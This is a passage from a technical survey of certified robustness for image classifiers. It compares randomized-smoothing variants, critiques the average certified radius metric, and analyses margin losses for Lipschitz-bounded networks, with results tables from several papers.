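which are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14 for the first image and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 for the second. The full loss is

L = E[ w_e(x) · ( L_soft + w_r(x) · L_con ) ].

L_soft is the cross-entropy with the soft labels. L_con is the consistency loss, which raises R_σ by penalising disagreement between the predictions on two noisy copies. The weight w_e corrects for some values of σ being the best choice much more often than others. The weight w_r grows with the image's classification radius, since an image with a small R_c does not need a large R_σ.

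In tests on CIFAR-10, soft labels made the estimator choose the best σ less often, but fewer images lost a large part of their radius. The consistency loss also reduced how often it chose the best σ, but R_σ limited the final radius for far fewer images, and certified accuracy improved at large radii.

After training the estimator, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the image classifier on denoised images with ordinary cross-entropy, using the σ that the estimator picks for each image. One round was usually enough.

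Measuring the radii takes the most computation. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about 19.5 hours on one graphics card. On ImageNet, the measurements alone took 42 hours on 128 cards, or about 5,400 card-hours.

### Dual smoothing compared with a fixed σ

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a diffusion denoiser, a vision transformer and N = 10,000. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest that certifies the image. Certified accuracy in per cent was:

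| Method | Classifier or denoiser fine-tuned | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | No | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | No | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | No | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual smoothing | No | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale | Yes | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
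| Dual smoothing | Yes | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are relative gains over Multiscale, not percentage-point gains over a fixed σ. At radius 0.5, the 15.6% gain is a rise from 39.2% to 45.3%.

Dual smoothing's results are much weaker when compared with a fixed σ. With the same unchanged classifier, σ = 0.5 certifies more images than dual smoothing at every radius it can reach, and this holds even after Sun and colleagues fine-tune the classifier for dual smoothing. Dual smoothing can certify some images beyond radius 1.6, the largest radius that σ = 0.5 can certify with the number of samples used, while keeping much higher accuracy at small radii than σ = 1. But under 10% of images have these larger certified radii, and at radius 0.5 dual smoothing's accuracy is 4 to 8 points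 lower than that of σ = 0.5.

The pattern is the same on ImageNet. A fixed σ of 0.5 with no fine-tuning certifies 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, while dual smoothing with fine-tuning certifies 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing certifies 17.0%, less than both Multiscale (25.2%) and a fixed σ of 1 (24.0%).

A perfect estimator could never do worse than a fixed σ from its own list, so the losses come from wrong choices and from a small R_σ. Choosing is easier from a shorter list. With only 0.25 and 0.5 to choose from and no fine-tuning, dual smoothing had 78.4% accuracy at r = 0, 5 points more than a fixed σ of 0.5. It was 1 to 3 points worse at radii between 0.5 and 1.25 and slightly better at 1.5. Adding 0.75 to the original list of three made the results worse at every radius.

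The proof also allows a different classifier for each σ, since the choice of classifier cannot change within R_σ either. The variance estimator then selects which specialized classifier to use. Sun and colleagues combined a classifier fine-tuned for σ = 0.25 with a network from their earlier work for σ = 1, and the combination outperformed one built on unchanged classifiers. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

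### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Denoised smoothing avoids training the classifier on noise but needs a large second network and thousands of passes through it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), aims to do without the denoiser, the noise training and nearly all the passes. It replaces the votes on noisy copies with a calculation from a single clean image:

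1. Approximate the network's last hidden layer by a linear function around x, φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + J_φ(x)ε, where J_φ is the matrix of derivatives.
2. Gaussian noise on the input then gives class scores that are approximately Gaussian. Compute their mean μ and covariance Σ, including some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A formula known as the Laplace bridge gives its parameters for K classes:

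 α_k = (1/Σ_kk) · ( 1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_k}/K²) Σ_l e^{−μ_l} ).

4. Draw 100,000 lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class comes out on top. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A and the bound into a radius, as CERTIFY does.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes very little compute. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, one network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

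The count in step 4 doesn't measure how the network behaves on noisy images. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of lists, but not the error from the approximations in steps 1 to 3. The linear approximation is accurate only for small changes to the image, but the noise is large. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the covariance of the scores is small, but their result assumes the linear approximation. The algorithm doesn't subtract the error of the linear approximation or of the Dirichlet approximation from p_A. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to the approximate probabilities, because it requires p_A to be the probability that one fixed function returns the class under Gaussian noise.

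Lin and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the errors are huge. Both rows below are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with classifiers that had no noise training:

| Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

The radii in the second row are not certificates for the smoothed classifier, although Lin and colleagues present them as stronger certified robustness. Ordinary smoothing measures p_A directly, and with 100,000 noisy copies it detects almost any majority for the correct class. It finds a majority for 8.4% of the images, while the approximation gives one for 85.4%. If both rows describe the same network, the approximation must be wrong about at least 77% of the test set. At radius 1.0, the approximation implies that three-quarters of the images have a p_A above 0.977,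 but direct sampling finds no such images. On ImageNet, the figures at r = 0 are 67.0% with the approximation and 0.4% with direct sampling. The experiment therefore does not show that a network can do without noise training or a denoiser.

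## How the smoothed classifiers compare, and what the average radius hides

The results for denoised smoothing depend heavily on large pretrained networks, so they are a poor guide to which training objective works best. Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, using the same 110-layer residual network and standard CERTIFY settings for every method. They certified released models where these existed and retrained the rest with the original settings.

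### Seven training methods on one network

The table gives the ACR and the certified accuracy in per cent. The last row at each noise level is Sun and colleagues' own method, which discards or downweights hard images and searches for noise that causes errors.

| Noise level | Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
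| | MACER | 0.529 | 78.7 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Consistency | 0.547 | 75.8 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SmoothMix | 0.543 | 77.1 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.564 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
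| | MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0 |
| | SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 |
| | Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0 |
| | SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
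| | MACER | 0.760 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| | SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| | Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| | SmoothMix | 0.788 | 42.4 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 |

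At σ = 0.5, the ACR rises from 0.562 with Gaussian training to 0.760 with Sun and colleagues' method, while accuracy at radius 0 falls from 68.7% to 59.3%. Gaussian training is the most accurate method at radius 0 for every noise level, but the least accurate at large radii. The other methods overtake it at a radius of roughly 0.25 when σ is 0.5, and roughly 0.5 when σ is 1.

The same pattern is weaker on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rises from 28.6% with Gaussian training to 37.8% with SmoothMix. Accuracy at radius 0 falls from 57.2% to 54.6%, which is not much more than the sampling error for 500 images. At σ = 1, CAT-RS has the same accuracy at radius 0 as Gaussian training, 43.6%, and higher certified accuracy at every larger radius that Sun and colleagues list. This seems to be an exception to their conclusion that all these methods lose accuracy on hard images.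 However, the ImageNet baseline has the same ACRs at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 as the one that Jeong and Shin published in 2020, so it is probably an older model trained with one noise draw per image.

### How extra noise draws improve the baseline

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues trained the Gaussian baseline with four noise draws per image, the number that CAT-RS uses. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, the paper that introduced CAT-RS, lists one draw for its Gaussian model at σ = 0.25, and its models at the other noise levels presumably used one as well. The two baselines differ considerably:

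| Noise level | ACR, one draw | ACR, four draws | r = 0, one draw | r = 0, four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.486 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.511 | 0.534 | 47.1 | 51.5 |

At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS leads the one-draw Gaussian baseline by 0.138 in ACR but the four-draw baseline by only 0.076, so nearly half of its lead disappears when Gaussian training gets the same number of draws as CAT-RS. The lead shrinks by about a sixth at σ = 0.5, from 0.232 to 0.195, and by less than a tenth at σ = 1.

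The loss of accuracy at radius 0 is also larger when measured against the stronger baseline. CAT-RS loses 0.3, 3.4 and 3.9 points at the three noise levels compared with one-draw Gaussian training, but 5.0, 6.4 and 8.3 points compared with four-draw training. At σ = 0.25, MACER is more accurate at radius 0 than one-draw training, with 79.5% against 76.6%.

The share of the improvement that comes from the extra draws is less certain at σ = 0.5. When Jeong, Kim and Shin repeated one-draw Gaussian training five times and tested on 2,000 images, the mean ACR was 0.541 with a standard deviation of 0.011. Their published 0.525 may therefore come from an unlucky run. Zhai and colleagues' sixteen-draw model without the hinge scores close to Sun and colleagues' four-draw model at σ = 0.25 but well below it at σ = 0.5.

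Four draws also take roughly four times as much computation per epoch as one, and the main table compares networks of the same size without equalising training computation. Jeong, Kim and Shin list sixteen draws for MACER, two to eight for SmoothAdv, and two each for consistency and SmoothMix. The search steps in SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and CAT-RS add more computation.

### Differences between papers and between runs

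SmoothMix at σ = 1 has an ACR of 0.773 and 45.1% accuracy at radius 0 in the CAT-RS paper, but 0.788 and 42.4% in Sun and colleagues' table. At σ = 0.25, its two reported ACRs are 0.553 and 0.543, so CAT-RS leads it by 0.009 or 0.019, depending on which is used. MACER at σ = 1 has an ACR of 0.744 in one paper and 0.760 in the other.

The choice of comparison can also inflate a gain. Jeong, Kim and Shin report improving the previous best result at σ = 1 from 0.773, for SmoothMix, to 0.815. But SmoothAdv scores 0.790 at that noise level in their own table, so the gain over the best earlier method is 0.025, not 0.042.

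In their repeated runs on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the ACR was about 0.003 for CAT-RS and consistency, 0.006 for SmoothMix and 0.015 for SmoothAdv. A difference of less than 0.01 between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, especially when SmoothAdv is one of the two.

Sun and colleagues' claim to have the best ACR at every noise level is also doubtful at the two lower ones. At σ = 0.25, their main table shows 0.564 for their method and 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the mean of three runs of their method is 0.561. At σ = 0.5, the mean is 0.759 and CAT-RS has 0.757. The lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs only at σ = 1, where the mean is 0.843 and CAT-RS has 0.815.

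ACR also influenced which versions of the methods were compared. For each baseline, Jeong, Kim and Shin chose the published settings with the highest ACR. For SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, those settings included the one-step adversary, which raised ACR but lowered accuracy at radius 0 by about 3 points. Sun and colleagues' SmoothMix figures at this noise level are close to those of the version with the adversary. Some of the accuracy lost at radius 0 therefore comes from the choice of settings rather than the training method itself.

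### How a constant classifier can score well

Because the certified accuracy curves of two methods often cross, Jeong and Shin adopted the ACR as a single number for comparing methods that trade accuracy for robustness differently. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. They prove that for any classification problem and any target ACR, a classifier that always returns the same class exceeds the target if the certification budget is large enough.

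The proof is short. With K classes, at least a share 1/K of the test images belongs to the most common one. The constant classifier labels these correctly on every noisy copy, so each has the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. Hence

ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

and the right-hand side grows without limit as N increases. To exceed a target A, it is enough that N > log α / log Φ(AK/σ). (Sun and colleagues print this fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.)

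A constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies. For it to exceed 0.760 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, CERTIFY would need more than 10⁵² copies per image. With the usual 100,000, its ACR is only 0.19. The problem is more noticeable at σ = 1, where the constant classifier reaches 0.38, compared with 0.534 for Gaussian training, even though the constant classifier mislabels nine images in ten.

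A toy example with two equally common classes and σ = 1 shows how the budget can change a ranking. One classifier always returns the same class. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version labels every image correctly. Sun and colleagues give these ACRs:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
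| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, though the differences at 100 and 200 copies are tiny. Under the standard settings, with 100,000 copies, the constant classifier is well ahead despite being wrong on half of the images. Its ACR is 1.91, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28, the radius for p_A = 0.9.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. No perturbation changes the constant classifier's output, and its average radius reflects that. But few people would choose it over a classifier that is right on every image and certifies a radius of nearly 1.3.

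### Which images account for the gains

The same problem affects real networks, because the certified radius rises steeply when p_A is close to 1, while a small increase in an image's p_y leaves the ACR unchanged if p_y stays below one half.

For each network, Sun and colleagues plotted how the share of noisy copies it labels correctly varies across test images. They call this share p_A, but it is p_y because they count correct answers. Compared with Gaussian training, the other methods leave more test images with p_y near 0 and more with p_y near 1. At all three noise levels, Gaussian training has the largest fraction of images with p_y above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' own method has the smallest fraction for thresholds below 0.75.

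These distributions show that the other methods misclassify more images. The practical damage is to images whose p_y falls from above one half to below it. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 matters less, since the smoothed classifier is wrong either way. At σ = 0.5, the difference in accuracy at radius 0 means that at least 9.4% of the test images are classified correctly with Gaussian training but misclassified, or left without an answer, with Sun and colleagues' method. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that could have a high ACR while never learning certain difficult faces.

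To find out whether training itself favours easy images, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly an average image pulls on the network's weights. They took trained networks at σ = 0.5 and computed the length of the gradient separately for easy and hard images:

| Training | Easy-to-hard ratio | Hard images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 7.1 | 30.5 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
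| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Gaussian | 0.45 | 22.7 | 10.1 |

An easy image's gradient is less than half as large as a hard one's in Gaussian training and more than four times as large in CAT-RS. The high ratio in CAT-RS is expected, because its worst-noise loss applies mostly to images with high p_y. The ratio is only a rough guide to what a method learns, since gradients from different images can cancel each other. It also does not follow the ACR closely. Consistency has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR, and CAT-RS has four times SmoothMix's ratio but an ACR only 0.02 higher.

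Sun and colleagues also reviewed 13 papers from major machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2024, all of which proposed general-purpose methods and used Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure. Ten adapted the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported the ACR, and seven of the ten claimed the best results without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues say these seven claims rest solely on the ACR, which is a little too strong, because a paper can also show an improvement over a useful range of radii. The three papers that did improve at every radius concern ensembles of networks, denoising autoencoders and diffusion-based purification, so they change more than the classification loss of a single network.

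### The case for large radii

Certified accuracy does improve at large radii, so the gains there are not an artefact of averaging. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rises from 9.4% with Gaussian training to 27.1% with CAT-RS and 29.0% with Sun and colleagues' method. At σ = 1 and radius 2.5, it rises from 2.3% to 14.2% and 16.1% respectively. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is real progress. These networks are the better choice for someone who expects perturbations of length 1.5 and gets no benefit from a smaller guarantee, even though they label fewer unaltered images correctly.

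Users can also choose the noise level. A user who needs only a small radius would not normally pick σ = 1, so the heavy losses there at radius 0 may not matter in practice. For this reason, Sun and colleagues propose reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. Their main table does not do this, but its figures give the following results:

| Training | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
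|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
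| Sun and colleagues | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

Sun and colleagues designed their method to exploit the weakness of ACR, yet it comes first at every positive radius in this table. Some of its leads are too small to be meaningful, particularly at 0.75. Gaussian training is best only at radius 0. By the measure Sun and colleagues recommend, concentrating on easy images looks like a good strategy for anyone who needs a certificate.

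The table makes every method look better than it would in practice, because each row combines up to three networks with different noise levels. A deployed system has to fix one noise level before it receives the input, unless it uses something like dual smoothing. A single network still trades accuracy at small radii against accuracy at large radii.

### Reporting the distribution of p_y

The best accuracy over noise levels still depends on the certification budget, and budgets differ because certification is expensive. *RRISE* (2026) puts the cost of certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 noisy copies each at over 1,500 GPU-hours. When budgets vary, Sun and colleagues recommend measuring p_y with a large number of copies and publishing its distribution over the test set. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for another budget:

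1. Choose a radius, a number of copies N and a failure probability α.
2. Find the smallest p_y that would be enough to certify this radius.
3. Read off the share of test images with at least that p_y.

For example, with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01, an image needs a p_y of at least 0.81 to be certified at radius 0.5, whereas 0.69 would be enough with unlimited copies. For Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of the test images reach 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. Calculating this requires no further passes through the network.

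Interpolating in the main table gives roughly 26% for Gaussian training under the same conditions. With 100,000 copies, both networks certify 36.5% of images at this radius. Networks with many images at high p_y therefore have an advantage when few copies are used, even at a moderate radius.

If one network has a larger share of images with p_y above the threshold, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better under any sampling budget. CAT-RS beats SmoothMix in this sense at σ = 0.5. Often the two networks' curves cross and neither is better overall. Measurements from 100,000 noisy copies can predict results for smaller budgets but not the largest radii for a much bigger one, because they cannot reliably distinguish a p_y of 0.99999 from one of 0.999999.

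For a fixed noise level, the distribution of p_y contains essentially the same information as the curve of certified accuracy against radius, but with a different emphasis. At σ = 0.5, values of p_y from 0.5 to 0.9 cover four-fifths of the range of p_y but about a third of the range of radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an average that weights all thresholds between 0.5 and 1 equally to estimate how much certified accuracy is lost with a smaller budget.

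With the same equal weighting, the methods differ little on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Interpolating between the published radii gives an average certified accuracy of about 50% for Gaussian training, 51% for SmoothMix and Sun and colleagues' full method, and 52 to 53% for the other four. Discarding and reweighting without the noise search does best, at about 54%, although its ACR of 0.672 is lower than that of every method in the main table except Gaussian training. This average is no more objective than ACR, since it gives very little weight to large radii, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of weights.

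### What researchers have reported since

Sun and colleagues presented their critique at a conference in mid-2025, and the response so far looks mixed. Hedayatnia and colleagues, writing in September 2025, still report ACR alongside certified accuracy at each radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, from the same month, also treats ACR as a main quantity, though it analyses both measures through the distribution of p_A. In 2026, Lin and colleagues compared methods by certified accuracy at each radius, but Cohen and colleagues had already done so in 2019, so their choice is not a sign that the critique changed anyone's practice.

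The clearest change comes from the same research group. In their December 2025 paper on dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy at each radius and leave ACR out of the main results. They also let the noise level vary with the input, which their critique had suggested as a way to avoid tying a method to one σ. However, their main results omit the distribution of p_y, even though they certify with 10,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000.

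## Margin losses for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

All the methods so far certify a smoothed classifier, so each certificate takes thousands of noisy copies of the image. If a network's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs) is known, one pass on the clean image gives a certified radius. Training needs neither noise nor attacks, but the objective still determines how large the radii are.

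### From the score gap to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores (logits), and suppose that its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most L:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

M(x) = F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x).

It is positive when the network is right. If a perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector v, the lead of class y over class j changes by v_y − v_j. This is at most √2‖v‖₂, and so at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The lead therefore stays positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below

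R = M(x) / (√2·L).

For L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, R is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up by 0.25, which produces a tie. The score vector then moves a distance of √(0.25² + 0.25²), also about 0.35.

Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. With L = 1, these radii require gaps of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so the image in the example is certified at the first two radii but not the third.

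A large margin M doesn't show robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known, because doubling every score doubles both M and L without making the network more robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a standard network can have a much larger margin at an image than a Lipschitz-bounded network, yet a much smaller change to the image can reduce that margin to zero.

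As with smoothing, the certificate is only a lower bound on robustness. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one of its CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was 76.1%, 69.7% and 62.6% at the three radii, while certified accuracy was 69.9%, 55.3% and 40.4%. The true robust accuracy at each radius lies between the two figures, which are 22 points apart at the largest radius.

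### Keeping the constant small

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and for common activations such as ReLU it is 1. In an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to give useful radii.

Orthogonal layers solve the problem by preserving the length of every vector, so the product stays at 1 however many layers there are. The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer of Lai and colleagues builds its weight matrix from an unrestricted matrix V:

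W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This negates the component of the input in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), instead stores orthogonal matrices directly and uses an update rule that keeps them orthogonal.

The alternative is to estimate each layer's largest singular value during training and include the resulting Lipschitz constant L in the loss. Hu and other colleagues did this in an earlier network, LiResNet. Training can then enlarge a certified radius by widening the gap or reducing L, whereas with orthogonal layers it can only widen the gap.

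### Cross-entropy with a temperature and an offset

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of images with M above √2·Lε. The most direct surrogate is the hinge loss max{√2·Lε − M, 0}. Its derivative with respect to M is −1 for every image below the target radius and 0 for images beyond it. Unlike MACER's hinge, it also applies to misclassified images.

Plain cross-entropy has no target radius. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin, so its gradient with respect to M has magnitude 1/(1 + e^M). This is 0.62 for a misclassified image with M = −0.5, 0.38 at M = 0.5 and 0.12 at M = 2. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, even if the image has not reached the desired radius. Singla and colleagues argued in 2022 that cross-entropy is unsuitable for Lipschitz networks because it fails to enlarge margins.

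But the push never stops. At M = 1 the certified radius is 0.71, well beyond 108/255, yet the image still gets 70% of the push it got at M = 0.5. A Lipschitz-bounded network cannot satisfy the loss by scaling up all its scores, as an ordinary network could, so it may use limited capacity on images that are already safe.

Prach and Lampert added two settings in 2022 that address both problems. Their loss is

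t · CE( softmax( (F(x) − m·e_y)/t ), y ),

where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The offset m lowers the correct class's score before the softmax, so the network must lead by m to get the loss that a tie would otherwise give. The temperature t controls how sharply the push falls around that point. As t approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge max{m − M, 0}, and setting m to √2·Lε makes ε the target.

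### Rewarding the certificate directly

Singla and colleagues' own remedy, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy:

CE − γ · max{M(x), 0}.

Since the certified radius is proportional to the margin, this encourages a larger radius, much as MACER does but without a threshold. It adds a gradient of size γ with respect to the margin for every correctly classified image, however large its margin already is, and adds none for misclassified images.

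Lai and colleagues object that the gradient jumps when an image becomes correctly classified. With two classes and γ = 0.5, its magnitude doubles from 0.5 to 1 at M = 0. They also object that the penalty's gradient tends to infinity as the correct class's probability approaches 1. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the margin stays at γ, so the penalty does not make the weight gradients explode. The main problem is that the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy at large margins. At M = 2, the penalty contributes 0.5 to the gradient and the cross-entropy only 0.12, so images with the largest margins keep influencing training long after they have passed the usual radii.

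### The extra class in GloRo networks

Globally robust (GloRo) networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, build the target radius into the output. They add a class meaning "not certified", with the score

F_⊥(x) = max_{j≠ŷ} F_j(x) + √2·Lε,

where ŷ is the class with the highest ordinary score. The added amount is the most that a perturbation of length ε could take off the lead. (Leino and colleagues use a separate constant for each pair of classes, which is tighter.) The extra class therefore wins exactly when the certified radius is below ε. Training uses cross-entropy over all the scores, with the true class as the target.

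Suppose again that L = 1, and that the correct class scores 0.5 and the other class 0. For a target of 72/255, the extra class scores 0.40, so the network predicts the correct class. For 108/255, the extra class scores 0.60, so the network returns "not certified". Compared with plain cross-entropy, the 108/255 target lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.62 to 0.37 and raises the size of the gradient on its score from 0.38 to 0.63. Images that just miss the target therefore get a much stronger gradient. The gradient also grows at M = 2, from 0.12 to 0.28, even though an image with that margin already meets the target.

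The extra score depends on only one wrong class, the runner-up. A later loss, EMMA ("efficient margin maximisation"), adjusts the scores of all the wrong classes before computing the cross-entropy. This presumably helps when there are many classes and the runner-up keeps changing. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with EMMA and set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius.

### Logit annealing

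Lai and colleagues want the opposite of certificate regularisation, a loss that lets go of images once their margins are large. Their logit-annealing loss is

−t (1 − p_y)^β log p_y,

where p_y is the correct class's probability after the temperature and offset of Prach and Lampert. They use t = 0.75, m = 2 and β = 5. The extra factor (1 − p_y)^β shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

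Differentiating each loss with respect to the margin shows which images it favours. The figures below are for two classes and L = 1:

| Loss | M = −0.5 | M = 0.5 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | none | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Hinge with target 108/255 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature and offset | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
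| Certificate regularisation, γ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Logit annealing | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Logit annealing pushes an image at M = 0.5 sixteen times as hard as one at M = 2, whereas the ratio for certificate regularisation is only 1.4.

The argument for annealing is that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues support this with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the average margin loss when the network's complexity is low. Their bound on the complexity is L times the average length of an image, divided by the largest margin. A mid-grey CIFAR image has a length of about 28 and the largest margin they observed was about 2, so the complexity bound is about 14. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the resulting lower bound is far below zero and doesn't exclude any possible loss. Their observation that no margin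 exceeded 2, even with a larger γ, is better evidence.

Training the same small BRO network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Loss | r = 0 | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| Certificate regularisation | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |

Certificate regularisation and logit annealing both beat cross-entropy at every positive radius. Lai and colleagues say that certificate regularisation increases margin but reduces accuracy on clean images, though here it lowers that accuracy by only 0.1 points. A separate analysis on CIFAR-100 fits the gradients better. The variance of the certified radii was 0.073 with cross-entropy, 0.100 with certificate regularisation and 0.080 with logit annealing, so the constant reward does spread the radii out.

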